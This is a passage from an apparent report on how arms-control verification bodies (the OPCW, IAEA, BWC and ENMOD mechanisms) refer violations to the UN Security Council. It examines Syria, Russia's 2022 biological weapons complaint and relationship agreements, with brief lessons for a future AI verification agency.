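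Lavrov was right about the law. Most of the resolution bound Syria, because Article 25 of the Charter obliges UN members to carry out the Security Council's decisions. In paragraph 21, however, the Council made a promise about its own future conduct. The paragraph specified no measures, so no government could have frozen a bank account or stopped a shipment under it. The Council would first have to pass another resolution choosing the measures, which any permanent member could veto. Governments that had voted for paragraph 21 had no enforceable duty under the Charter to vote for those measures later.

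The paragraph also did not specify who would establish a violation, or by what standard of proof. Lavrov's standard was close to certainty, whereas OPCW investigators later reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria had used chemical weapons. If Council members had agreed on a standard in 2013, Russia would have found it harder to object to the evidence, though it could still have used its veto. They could have avoided a second vote only by writing sanctions that took effect automatically.

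### The vote of 28 February 2017

By late 2016 a joint investigation body of the UN and the OPCW had found the Syrian armed forces responsible for three attacks with toxic chemicals in 2014 and 2015, and Islamic State for a fourth. France, the United Kingdom and the United States then proposed the measures the Security Council had promised. Their draft resolution listed 21 Syrian individuals, companies and organisations. It would have frozen the assets of all 21, banned the individuals from travelling, and restricted supplies of chlorine and other materials. It would also have created a committee that could add names to the list.

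The United Nations' *Double Veto Prevents Security Council from Adopting Draft Resolution* reports that nine members voted in favour, exactly the number required, but two permanent members, Russia and China, vetoed the draft. Bolivia also voted against, and Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan abstained.

The French, Japanese and Swedish delegates reminded the others of the 2013 commitment. In the UN's summary of the debate, neither Russia nor China responded to this. China said that investigations were still under way and that a vote would harm the peace talks. Russia called the findings uncorroborated and complained of "suspicious sources". Ethiopia, which abstained, thought the investigators had gathered "sufficient information" but not sufficient evidence. Egypt and Bolivia objected, more fairly, that the investigators had not themselves accused the people and companies on the list.

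These objections concerned who was guilty and how much the evidence proved, but paragraph 21 applied to the use of chemical weapons "by anyone" in Syria. Russia's delegate, Vladimir Safronkov, told the same meeting that Al Nusra and other terrorist groups had widely used toxic substances. So even by Russia's account, the condition had been met and the Security Council was obliged to impose measures on someone. It could avoid doing so because the paragraph specified neither the measures nor their target.

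A sarin attack hit the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. Later that month Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have condemned the reported attack and called on Syria to cooperate with an investigation. Ten Council members supported the draft, according to UN News' *Russia blocks Security Council action on reported use of chemical weapons* (2017). In October the joint investigators concluded that Syria was responsible for this attack too.

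### The OPCW's own penalty

The OPCW's members could take measures of their own, which no permanent member could veto. In 2018 the Conference directed the agency's staff to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. In their first report, in April 2020, the staff found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on Ltamenah, in the west of the country, on 24 and 30 March 2017, and chlorine on its hospital on 25 March. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* points out that this was the first time the staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons.

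This time the members followed the steps of Article XII. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria ninety days to declare the weapons and facilities used for the attacks, declare any other chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. The Director General reported in October that Syria had done none of this. On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Executive Council and hold office, in a decision published as the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021).

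Before it suspended Syria's rights, the OPCW had not suspended those of any member since its foundation in 1997, as Quinn and Masterson (2021) note in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*. The vote was 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to a news report on SpaceWar. The motion passed even though Russia and China voted against it. It would have failed by 42 votes if the Conference had required two thirds of all 193 members, or 129 votes.

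The suspension was a mild penalty. The convention does not allow the OPCW to expel a member, and the sponsors stressed in a statement published by the OPCW (2021) that they did not intend to exclude Syria from the agency's organs. Syria could still attend and speak, and it still had to submit declarations and admit inspectors. Losing its vote was unlikely to change the conduct of a government that had dropped chlorine on a hospital.

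The Conference based the suspension on paragraph 2 of Article XII and did not invoke paragraph 4, the referral clause. It only told the Director General to send a copy of its decision to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The members probably saw no point in referring a case that had been before the Security Council since 2013. A formal referral would have put their conclusion on record, but the Council already had information about Syria. The members can hardly have doubted that the case was grave enough to refer, since few cases could be graver than a member's repeated use of nerve gas.

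### Syria after Assad

President Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government opened sites and records to the inspectors. The Executive Council described the preceding period as "more than 11 years of obstruction" in its decision on the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025). In May 2026 the OPCW announced that dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets had been found, according to the Associated Press report *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (Naharnet, 2026). Syria amended its declaration in June.

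The Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. It acted by consensus on a draft from Qatar and cited a "significant change in circumstances" (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*).

In 2021 the Conference decided that it would return Syria's rights only after the Director General reported that Syria had completed every measure requested in 2020. Syria had not met that condition by 29 June 2026, when nineteen of the twenty-six issues raised by the inspectors were still open, as Abdulghany records in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which the Conference adopted in November 2025, had already let the Executive Council decide on reinstatement "taking into account any progress made". The members thus replaced a factual test with a political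 judgment, and declared that they were setting no precedent.

Waiving the original condition was sensible, since it would have kept a cooperative government under a penalty that its predecessor had earned. But the waiver suggests that members will drop a strict condition for lifting a penalty once the offending government has gone. A treaty could provide for this by letting the agency restore rights in stages as the state corrects its breaches.

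The Security Council still reviews the Syrian case under Resolution 2118. At a meeting in early September 2026 (automatic transcript in United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, reported that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. It was the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. The American delegate said that the munitions awaiting destruction included empty M4000 bombs, the type that OPCW investigators had identified in the sarin attacks on Ltamenah. Russia's delegate welcomed Syria's cooperation but blamed the long delay on the OPCW's staff, whom he accused of politicising the case. That accusation is hard to accept, because the finds of 2026 support what the staff had maintained for years, that Syria's declaration was incomplete.

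### What Resolution 2118 did achieve

The case for the resolution rests on the weapons that Syria did surrender. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and the substances used to make them. The last of this stockpile was shipped out of the country in June 2014, during a civil war, and by January 2016 the whole stockpile had been destroyed on an American ship and at several plants abroad. The OPCW (2026) reports that inspectors have also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. Kerry had told the Security Council that military force could have degraded Syria's chemical capability, whereas the resolution sought to eliminate it. Air strikes would almost certainly have left far more of the stockpile in Assad's hands.

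The 1,300 tonnes include only what Assad chose to declare. His government named 26 locations, and the OPCW has said it has reason to believe there were about a hundred more. The disarmament was still a large benefit, though incomplete, because nobody could use the surrendered sarin ingredients in the years of war that followed.

Paragraph 21 probably did little to make Syria give up its declared weapons. Syria handed them over after the United States had threatened to attack, under a deal that Russia, its main protector, had helped to make. Syrian forces were attacking with toxic chemicals in 2014, before the declared weapons had all been destroyed, so even a recent promise of Chapter VII measures did not deter them.

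The reporting arrangements lasted better because they did not need a new vote each time. The OPCW and the Security Council both asked for monthly reports in September 2013, and the OPCW (2026) issued the 149th in February 2026. When inspectors returned to Syria after Assad's fall, they already had a list of the questions his government had refused to answer.

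## Complaints lodged directly by states: the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which entered into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. NTI, an American non-profit organisation, counts 190 parties. The OPCW's inspectors recorded the gaps in Syria's declarations for more than a decade, but the BWC has no inspectors to keep such a record, and no governing board. A support unit helps the parties carry out the treaty but does not judge whether they comply, so a government that suspects another of cheating must make the accusation itself.

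### What Article VI provides

Under Article VI, a party that finds another party in breach may lodge a complaint with the Security Council. The complaint "should include all possible evidence confirming its validity", according to the text in the BWC Secretariat's *Mechanisms Available to States Parties* (2004). All parties must cooperate in any investigation the Council may initiate. The Council "shall inform" them of the results, although the convention cannot bind the Council.

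A government can lodge a complaint with the Security Council once it concludes that another state has breached the convention, even if no other government agrees. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, points out that the complaining state has to be certain of the breach, while the Council remains free to do nothing. The state also has to supply proof to get an investigation, even though the investigation might be what finds that proof. Goldblat (1997) observed in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that only a few states can collect such evidence. The Council may reject a complaint from a state that cannot.

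Any UN member can bring a dangerous dispute to the Council without relying on the convention. Article VI mainly adds a duty to cooperate, so a party that turned the Council's investigators away would be breaking the convention as well as defying the Council.

The treaty has no agency partly because its British originators thought verification impossible. Inspectors can check a country's uranium against its accounts, but bacteria reproduce, and the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. Goldblat adds that the negotiators considered biological weapons of little use in combat, so undetected cheating did not seem very dangerous. As a substitute for inspection, the British draft of 1969 would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that a state had used biological weapons and report to the Council. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019)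 describes how the final text bypassed the Secretary-General, which let the permanent members veto investigations of themselves and their allies.

The negotiators also considered limiting the veto. According to Zanders, the early draft treaty came with a resolution for the Council to adopt when the treaty entered into force. It would have committed the Council to act on complaints, set out a procedure and excluded the veto. Goldblat records a suggestion that the permanent members waive the veto at least on investigations. The negotiators accepted neither idea. A waiver limited to investigations would have been a much smaller concession than Baruch sought in 1946, since a permanent member would have had to tolerate an inquiry but could still have vetoed any punishment.

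In 1991 the parties invited the Council to consider any complaint "immediately", but they did not say how it should investigate one. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have created an organisation to carry out inspections. One draft had a referral clause much like the Chemical Weapons Convention's, but made referral optional. The United States rejected the protocol in 2001.

### Consultation, and accusations that went no further

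Article V obliges the parties to consult one another about any problem in applying the convention. At their review conferences between 1980 and 1991, they developed this into a formal consultative meeting, which any party can request. Sweden had wanted a consultative committee to establish the facts before the Council considered the political questions, but it got only part of this. The meeting reaches conclusions by consensus, so an accused government can block any finding against itself. A state can take a complaint to the Council without holding a consultative meeting first.

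Cuba requested the first such meeting in 1997. It accused the United States of releasing *Thrips palmi*, a crop-eating insect, from a fumigation aircraft that crossed the island in October 1996. The United States denied the accusation and opposed Cuba's request for an investigation. After three days of meetings and several months of written comments, the British chairman reported that a definitive conclusion had "not proved possible", partly because of the technical complexity and the time that had passed. Cuba did not take the case to the Security Council, where the United States could have vetoed an inquiry.

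A more serious case never even reached a consultative meeting. In the spring of 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. In March 1980 the United States accused the Soviet Union of running an offensive weapons programme, but the Soviet Union blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. The two governments held talks, and groups of scientists examined the Soviet explanation. In 1992 Russia admitted that it had breached the convention. The United States did not lodge a complaint under Article VI in the twelve years between its accusation and Russia's admission.

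In 1981 the United States also accused the Soviet Union of involvement in spraying fungal toxins, known as "Yellow Rain", in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Goldblat reports that several laboratories failed to confirm the toxins, and that scientists found the yellow material to be largely the excrement of wild honeybees. The United States made both accusations within two years, and the other parties had no impartial body to tell them which to believe.

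### Russia's complaint of October 2022

Ten days after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia announced that it had found evidence there of a military biological programme financed by the United States. It relied heavily on documents it said its forces had captured in Ukrainian laboratories. According to Zanders, many of these had been on public websites for years. They described projects under an American programme, begun when the Soviet Union broke up, to stop weapons and expertise from spreading. Quinn (2022) reports in *Russia Loses Bid for UN Probe of Ukraine, United States* that the American ambassador to the UN, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said Russia itself had taken part in this kind of cooperation for nearly two decades.

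Russia raised the matter in the Council three times that spring without result. On 13 June it sent the United States a list of questions and asked for answers within ten days. The United States replied that some of the attachments were unreadable and asked for legible copies. Russia refused and on 29 June requested a consultative meeting, the second in the convention's history.

Ninety governments attended the meeting in Geneva, which held its main sessions from 5 to 9 September. In *Biological weapon allegations*, Lentzos groups them by what they said. Forty-two states, not counting the accused, rejected the allegations. Eight, including China and Iran, supported Russia's use of the procedure or thought it had raised questions that needed answers, but only Russia alleged a breach. Twelve took no side, and twenty-five made no public statement. The meeting ended without consensus.

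On 24 October Russia became the first party to invoke Article VI. Its 310-page file repeated the information it had presented in Geneva. It attached a draft resolution under which all fifteen Council members would form a commission to investigate the claims and report by 30 November. The commission would have included Russia and the United States, which Russia had accused, but not Ukraine, which it had also accused. The draft did not specify who would chair the commission, how it would gather evidence or whether it would visit any laboratory. A visit would have needed Ukraine's consent, and Russia would already have controlled any laboratory in occupied territory for months.

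Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) describes two rounds of negotiation, on 26 and 31 October. Some members asked for a precise mandate and working methods, since the first investigation under Article VI would set a precedent for later ones. Russia put its draft to the vote unchanged on 2 November. China and Russia voted in favour, France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and all ten elected members abstained. The draft received only two of the nine votes it needed, so the three negative votes did not count as vetoes.

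The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) reports that several members cited the quality of the evidence when explaining why they abstained. Norway said it had reviewed the annexed documents, found mostly Russia's own assertions and interpretations, and concluded that Russia had not shown "probable cause" for an investigation. Ghana wanted "a compelling prima facie case" before the Council opened a formal inquiry. Mexico and Brazil said the complaint did not meet the conditions of Article VI, and Mexico added that no commission could complete an investigation in 28 days. China argued that Russia's questions had gone unanswered and that a fair investigation could settle them.

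Lentzos slightly overstates the case in concluding that thirteen members considered the allegations to be without evidence. India explained its vote by citing the need for consultation and a verification protocol, and the United Arab Emirates wanted wider agreement on how to use Article VI. Gabon had called for an independent inquiry six days earlier. Russia might have won some of these votes with a careful mandate and better evidence. According to Zanders, the elected members had agreed beforehand to abstain together, so their votes show little about what each of them thought of the allegations.

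Zanders also argues that the vote was procedural. The Council's president announced that the draft had failed "to obtain the required number of votes" and did not mention a permanent member's negative vote. But a substantive draft with only two supporters would also lack the required votes, so the announcement fits either reading. In 1945, the sponsors of the San Francisco conference had claimed the veto over investigations, and at least one permanent member's lawyers considered the Russian draft substantive. If Zanders were right, nine members could order an investigation over a permanent member's objection.

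After the defeat, Russia blocked any mention of the consultative meeting and the Council vote in the final document of the review conference that December. In August 2023 it told other parties that it could restart the consultations whenever it obtained new evidence.

### The duty to abstain

Some international lawyers think the Charter already removes the accused state's veto over an investigation. Article 27(3) provides that in decisions under Chapter VI "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". The Council's express power to investigate comes from Article 34, which is in Chapter VI. A complaint under the convention normally involves a dispute between the state that makes it and the state that denies it. If both sit on the Council, both should therefore abstain when it decides whether to investigate. The duty would not apply to votes on sanctions, which fall under Chapter VII.

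On this reading, Russia and the United States should both have abstained in November 2022. The draft would still have failed, because China would have been the only member in favour. Even with enough support, it could have been vetoed by France or the United Kingdom, since the rule restrains only the parties to a dispute and not their allies.

The abstention rule in Article 27(3) was a compromise made before the San Francisco conference. The United States and Britain held that no state should judge its own case, while the Soviet Union resisted any weakening of the veto. They agreed that parties to a dispute must abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement. Members observed the rule in about a dozen cases between 1946 and 1960. France and Britain abstained in 1946 on proposals about their troops in Syria and Lebanon, and Argentina abstained in 1960 on a resolution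 about Israel's abduction of Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. Since then only the United States has cited the rule as its reason for abstaining, when it abstained "in the spirit of" Article 27(3) in 1978 on a text criticising it for admitting the Rhodesian leader Ian Smith.

Long neglect has probably not abolished the duty to abstain. The Council's practice of not counting a permanent member's abstention as a veto gained legal force because UN members generally accepted it. They have not accepted neglect of the duty in the same way. Germany and the Nordic countries, among others, have complained about it in recent years. When Russia vetoed a resolution on its own invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Norway objected that Russia should have abstained, but it raised the objection only after the vote.

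Reviving the rule would be much harder than showing that it is still law. The International Court of Justice said in 1971 that the Council must first determine that a dispute exists and that certain members are parties to it. A permanent member can insist that this determination is substantive and veto it, which is a version of the double veto. It can also call the matter a "situation" instead of a dispute, or place it under Chapter VII. The jurist Hans Kelsen argued in 1950 that the Council should not count a vote cast in breach of the duty to abstain. But the other permanent members would then have to declare a resolution adopted despite a colleague's "no", knowing that the Council could later disregard their own votes in the same way.

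The United States had an unusually low-risk chance to revive the rule in 2022. The Russian draft was certain to fail, so the Americans could have abstained, cited Article 27(3) and challenged Russia to do the same. They voted "no", probably because they did not want a precedent that others could use against them. A new treaty could oblige its parties to abstain in such votes, but that obligation, like a promise not to use the veto, would not change how the Council counts votes.

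### State complaints and agency referral compared

The main advantage of a state complaint is that no majority can block it. A government that wants the IAEA to report a violation has to win a majority on the Board, whereas Article VI lets a single government go to the Council without any other state's support. It may not be able to do much there, though. Russia could submit its own resolution because it had a seat on the Council, but most parties to the convention would need a Council member to do it for them. Norway called it "deeply problematic" that the complainant had also drafted the Council's response.

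The Council also gets its evidence from an interested party, the complaining state. An agency's inspectors can take their own samples, document who has handled them and return to a site when answers are inconsistent. In 2022 the UN's disarmament office repeatedly told the Council that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but acknowledged that it had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. Russia used that admission to dismiss the office's statements. Goldblat had pointed out in 1997 that a wrongly accused state has no impartial body it can ask to clear its name. An agency would therefore have been useful to the accused states, Ukraine and the United States, as well as to a sincere accuser.

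State complaints can be very fast. The Council voted nine days after Russia complained, while the IAEA Board took some fifteen months to report its 2025 finding against Iran. But nine days left no time to establish the facts, and the proposed commission would have had to start from nothing. A complaint saves time only if the state making it already has convincing evidence.

A government faces no formal penalty for a false accusation under the convention. It can present the same file to a consultative meeting, the Security Council and a review conference, and then start again. Under the test-ban treaty, by contrast, the Executive Council must consider after an inspection whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for one. Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) proposes barring parties from basing a complaint on evidence that another formal body has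 already found inconclusive or insufficient. This rule would have stopped Russia in 2022, but it could also stop complaints made in good faith. A consultative meeting needs consensus, so an accused government can always prevent it from finding the evidence conclusive, as the Soviet Union could have done over Sverdlovsk. The proposal would be safer if independent experts assessed the evidence instead of the parties.

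The demand for "all possible evidence" also makes it harder for governments that rely on intelligence to complain. The accused state or its allies may sit on the Council, so convincing evidence could expose an informer or reveal what a satellite can see. Goldblat thought that governments might overlook violations for this reason. Governments can instead give an agency a lead in confidence, and its inspectors can look for evidence that they are free to publish. An AI agreement would probably depend on such leads, since a state that concealed a large data centre would not declare it. The agency would have to protect the source while testing the claim independently, so that it did not simply pass on one government's accusation as its own.

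### ENMOD's committee of experts

A treaty can add a fact-finding step without creating a permanent agency. The *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use of Environmental Modification Techniques* (1977), or ENMOD, bans the hostile use of techniques that could, for example, cause earthquakes or change the weather. Any party can ask the UN Secretary-General, the treaty's depositary, to convene a Consultative Committee of Experts, which he must do within one month. Each party may appoint an expert, and the Secretary-General or his representative chairs the committee. The experts can request information from states and international organisations, and the committee sends all parties a summary of its findings of fact.

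A party can then complain to the Security Council, or it can complain without using the committee. ENMOD also sets a lower threshold than the biological convention, because the complainant needs only "reason to believe" that another state is in breach. The complainant should supply "all relevant information" as well as all possible evidence. This wording suits a request for an investigation better, since it lets a government admit that it is not yet certain.

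The committee is weak because it may not vote on matters of substance. Its summary must include all the views and information presented to it, so a disputed case could end with a summary that records both the accusation and the denial. The experts also have no right to enter a site. In Russia's case, they could have questioned the documents and recorded the American and Ukrainian answers before the Council met, but they could not have inspected a laboratory without permission.

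Governments have shown little interest in the treaty. *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026), a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, records only two review conferences, in 1984 and 1992. When the UN asked the parties in 2013 whether they wanted a third, fewer than ten said yes. A committee that exists only on request has no staff who know the subject and no earlier inspections to check a new claim against. It could still be useful alongside a permanent agency, because a government could turn to it if the agency's governing board refused to take up its case. The committee's experts would need access to the agency's records and the right to publish separate conclusions when they disagree.

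## Relationship agreements between agencies and the United Nations

A government can complain to the Security Council under the Biological Weapons Convention as a member of the United Nations, but an agency has no such standing. It is a separate legal person, and its founding treaty binds the states that joined it but not the UN. A referral clause can therefore oblige the agency's governing board to send a report to the UN, but it cannot oblige UN officials to circulate the report or the Council to invite the Director General. The agency and the UN settle these matters in a second treaty, called a relationship agreement.

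The IAEA Statute required the agency's relationship agreement with the UN to cover the agency's reports to the UN and its consideration of UN resolutions. It also told a preparatory commission to start negotiating the agreement before the agency existed. The agreement took effect on 14 November 1957, the year the agency began work. Its text is in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959).

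The OPCW took longer to reach an agreement. The General Assembly asked for one in May 1997, but the two organisations did not sign it until October 2000. The text is annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2001). For three years the OPCW had a referral clause but no agreed channel for using it. In an emergency it could still have written to the Secretary-General, but the two sides would have had to improvise the rest of the process, including how to handle secret evidence.

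A third agreement, published by the United Nations (2000), covers only the Preparatory Commission, the provisional organisation for the test-ban treaty. It was the UN's first relationship agreement with a verification body since 1957, according to the CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission and the United Nations conclude an agreement to regulate their relationship*.

### Why these bodies are not specialised agencies

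The World Health Organization and UNESCO are specialised agencies of the UN. They are autonomous but report through the Economic and Social Council, which coordinates their work and cannot impose sanctions. The IAEA, the OPCW and the test-ban commission are not specialised agencies, and neither is the International Criminal Court, which has its own agreement with the UN.

In proposals circulated by the United Nations (1956), the United States wanted the UN to recognise the IAEA as a specialised agency, but the General Assembly decided, after a long discussion, to avoid the term. India's delegate recalled that decision at a closed meeting in May 1957, minuted in the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Thirtieth Meeting* (1957). The Soviet delegate said that the new agency stood much closer to the UN than the specialised agencies did. But the label alone would not have stopped the IAEA from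 reporting to the Security Council, since the American proposals had it doing so "when appropriate".

The label made more difference to the agency's access to the International Court of Justice. Article 96 of the Charter lets the General Assembly authorise UN organs and specialised agencies to request advisory opinions, which are not binding. The UN's legal counsel doubted that the Assembly could authorise a body that was neither. The UN nevertheless promised to take "the necessary action", and the Assembly gave the agency a general authorisation on the day it approved the agreement, as the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions Adopted without Reference to a Committee* (1957) records. The OPCW must ask the Assembly's permission for each request, and the test-ban commission's agreement does not give it a right to request opinions.

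The IAEA has never requested an opinion. Its Board could have asked whether Article XII.C allowed it to postpone its report on Iran.

The delegates of 1957 also argued over the preparatory commission's request that the UN recognise the agency as "primarily responsible" for international work on peaceful atomic energy. Ralph Bunche, a senior UN official, replied that the word "primarily" would irritate the specialised agencies. The International Labour Organization, for example, feared losing responsibility for the safety of workers in nuclear plants. The negotiators dropped the word, but put on record that the agency would have "the leading position in this field".

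An AI agency would probably have the same dispute with UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, which both already work on AI. The agency could avoid most of this dispute by claiming responsibility only for verifying compliance with its own agreement.

### The three texts compared

| Subject | IAEA, 1957 | OPCW, 2000 | Test-ban commission, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Autonomous organisation "under the aegis of the United Nations" | Independent, autonomous organisation | International organisation in a "working relationship" with the UN |
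| Reports to the Council | Must report noncompliance; sends other reports "when appropriate" | Must send grave cases through the Secretary-General; other reports need a mandate from the Executive Council | May report through the Secretary-General to the "principal organs concerned" |
| Attendance by the agency's head | At the Council's invitation | At the Council's invitation, and as the Executive Council mandates | At the invitation of the organ concerned |
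| Agenda items | May propose them; the Secretary-General brings them to the Council's attention | Same | Same, but without naming the Council |
| UN resolutions | Must consider them, and report on any action if asked | Director-General passes them to the relevant organs and reports back "as appropriate" | Executive Secretary does the same |
| Help on request | Must give the Council the information and assistance it requires | Must help the Council or the General Assembly, within the convention's limits | Must help the UN, within the treaty's limits |
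| Confidential information | May withhold it, except when the Council asks | May withhold it, with an unclear exception for requests | Same, and the UN must keep secret what it receives |

The test-ban commission's agreement does not mention the Security Council or violations of the treaty. This is reasonable while no state is bound by the treaty, but the full organisation would need a stronger agreement before it could refer a state to the Council.

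The IAEA agreement repeats the duty in Article XII.C of the Statute, so the agency has a duty to the UN, as well as to its own members, to report noncompliance. In principle, the UN could have complained about the delay over Iran, but its case would have been weak because the agreement sets no deadline either. The IAEA could not have asked the Court to settle the matter, because its right to seek opinions excludes questions about its relationship with the UN.

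The OPCW's members kept more control over their Director-General, who may brief the Security Council only "as duly mandated by the Executive Council". If the Executive Council treats that mandate as a matter of substance, any fourteen of its forty-one members can withhold it. The agreement also provides a milder option than referral, which lets the Conference instruct the Director-General to inform the Security Council and the General Assembly when it takes measures against a member under Article XII. The Conference's handling of its 2021 decision on Syria's voting rights is consistent with this provision.

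The UN Secretary-General is entitled to attend the IAEA Board's sessions, but the IAEA's Director General needs an invitation to address the Security Council. In 1956, the United States had proposed allowing the agency's representatives to take part in Council meetings that concerned it. An invitation is usually easy to get, because the Council treats it as a procedural matter. But the agreement does not guarantee a hearing to an agency head who wants to warn the Council on his own initiative.

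The rules on agenda items are also unequal. If the UN proposes an item to the IAEA, the Director General must put it on the provisional agenda. The preparatory commission wanted the Secretary-General to accept the same duty towards the General Assembly. Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld, who was chairing the meeting, refused. He said the Charter did not allow him to bind himself in that way and that he could only bring questions to the attention of UN bodies. In the two agreements of 2000, both sides make only this weaker commitment. None of the three agencies can therefore put its own report on the Council's agenda.

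A duty to "consider" UN resolutions does not oblige an agency to obey them. The Security Council's binding decisions apply to states, and Article 48 of the Charter requires those states to carry them out through the international agencies they belong to. The American proposals would have made the IAEA pay "due regard" to this obligation, but the final agreement left this out. It also left out a sentence about acting on resolutions with all possible promptness, which the negotiators had agreed in May 1957 to add. An AI agency may need to act on a Council resolution within days, so its agreement should include that sentence, with a time limit.

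### From Vienna to a Council document

The latest referral of Iran began on 1 September 2026, when the Director General reported to the Board that Iran still refused to engage with the agency. He added that inspectors could not verify the status of certain facilities or their associated nuclear material, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Eight days later the Board instructed him to report the case.

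Under the 1957 agreement, the Director General sends the Board's resolutions and his own report to New York. Article VII requires the UN Secretariat to circulate any written statement the agency submits for distribution to all members of the appropriate UN body, here the fifteen members of the Council. The Secretariat issues these statements as numbered Council documents. An OPCW report takes one more step, because the Director-General sends it to the Secretary-General, who forwards it to the Council with a covering letter.

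The agreement covers only distribution. A Council member has to ask for a meeting, and if another member objects, the Council needs nine votes to adopt the agenda.

Agencies have used the reporting provisions from the beginning. The IAEA cited Article III of its agreement when it submitted its second report to the General Assembly in 1958. The OPCW's agreement became important only in the Syrian case. Article II requires the OPCW to help the Secretary-General investigate alleged chemical attacks involving a state outside the convention. OPCW inspectors joined the UN team that investigated the Ghouta attack in August 2013, before Syria joined the convention. The two organisations then ran a joint mission to eliminate Syria's declared weapons and made an agreement with the Syrian government on the mission's status.

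A United Nations (2013) chart lists only the IAEA as reporting to the Security Council, while the United Nations (2015) version adds the OPCW. The OPCW's agreement had allowed such reports since 2000, so the addition probably reflects the monthly reports on Syria. The OPCW's two provisions for referring grave cases appear never to have been used, even during the Syrian war.

### Evidence too sensitive to send

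Article II of the IAEA's agreement with the UN lets the agency withhold information if it judges that disclosure would betray the confidence of a member or another source. In May 1957 Brazil's delegate, Carlos Bernardes, proposed adding the words "subject to the provisions of Article IX". He called this a clarification, and the committee agreed without debate. But Article IX obliges the agency to give the Security Council any information the Council requires to maintain or restore peace, so with the addition the agency could no longer withhold such information when the Council asked for it. The UN did not promise in return to keep the information secret.

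The OPCW's agreement is harder to interpret. It again makes an exception to confidentiality for requests from the Security Council, but the OPCW only has to answer them "in accordance with the provisions of the Convention", and the convention has its own annex on confidentiality. The OPCW could cite the annex to refuse a document, though the Council could reply that this would make the exception meaningless. The test-ban commission's agreement has the same circular wording, but it at least obliges the UN to "preserve the confidential character" of what it receives.

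Nuclear inspectors can usually report a violation without giving away anything dangerous. The IAEA could announce that it had found uranium metal in Syria without revealing how to build a reactor. An AI agency would often find this harder, because the evidence itself could be secret or dangerous. If it concluded that a company had exceeded a limit on training computation, its evidence might include the training code, the model's design and the chip records, which are much of what a competitor would want to steal. If it had to prove that a model could break into protected networks, the best evidence might be a working attack on software that banks and hospitals still use.

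Sending such evidence to the Security Council would show it to China and the United States, whose companies lead the field. Each could probably veto a request for information about its own companies, on the ground that the request is a substantive decision. Canada and South Korea could not protect their companies this way, so under the IAEA's wording, governments without a veto would have good reason to show inspectors as little as possible.

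The Council has handled sensitive evidence before by giving members different versions. In December 2002 the five permanent members received Iraq's full declaration on its weapons programmes, while the elected members received a copy edited to remove material useful for making weapons. That made some sense for nuclear designs, since all five already had nuclear weapons, but in an AI case the same arrangement would give the complete file to the governments best able to exploit it.

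Withholding all its evidence would make the agency easier to disbelieve. Russia dismissed the findings on Syrian chemical attacks in 2017 as uncorroborated, and a government that had seen only a summary of an AI agency's evidence could make the same complaint with more justification.

The duty to distribute papers applies only to statements that the agency presents for distribution, which allows a compromise. An AI agency could present its finding, its methods and its degree of certainty, and keep the underlying evidence on its own premises. Each Council member could send an expert to examine the evidence there under secrecy rules, and the relationship agreement would bind the UN to the same rules. The agency should withhold a working attack even from these experts until the software's maker has fixed the flaw, but send the rest of the report without waiting. Some leakage is still likely,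 since experts will remember what they learn about a rival's model design. The agency could reduce this risk by showing them only the records needed to check the disputed finding.

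## Officials who can bring a threat to the Council themselves

The UN Secretary-General can make the Security Council meet, while the heads of the IAEA and the OPCW need an invitation to address it. Article 99 of the Charter lets the Secretary-General bring to the Council's attention, without any government's agreement, any matter that "in his opinion" may threaten international peace and security. Rule 3 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure then requires its president to call a meeting.

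### Article 99 in practice

Sources disagree on how often Secretaries-General have used Article 99. JURIST's *Article 99 of the UN Charter* (2024) counts three formal uses before 2023, and Just Security's *UN Secretary-General Invokes Article 99 in Letter to Security Council on Gaza* counts six explicit ones. Sievers and Daws (2026), in *As Secretary-General candidates are encouraged to act under Article 99*, found totals ranging from four to more than a hundred. The counts differ because Secretaries-General have often raised a crisis in words close to the article's without citing it. Even Hammarskjöld's 1960 letter on the Congo did not cite Article 99, and he named it only when the Council met later that day.

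The table gives the main cases, including several in which the Secretary-General never named the article.

| Year | Crisis | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | North Korea's invasion of the South | The Council, already meeting at American request, called for a halt and then recommended military help for the South |
| 1960 | Collapse of order in the Congo | The Council met the same day and authorised a UN force |
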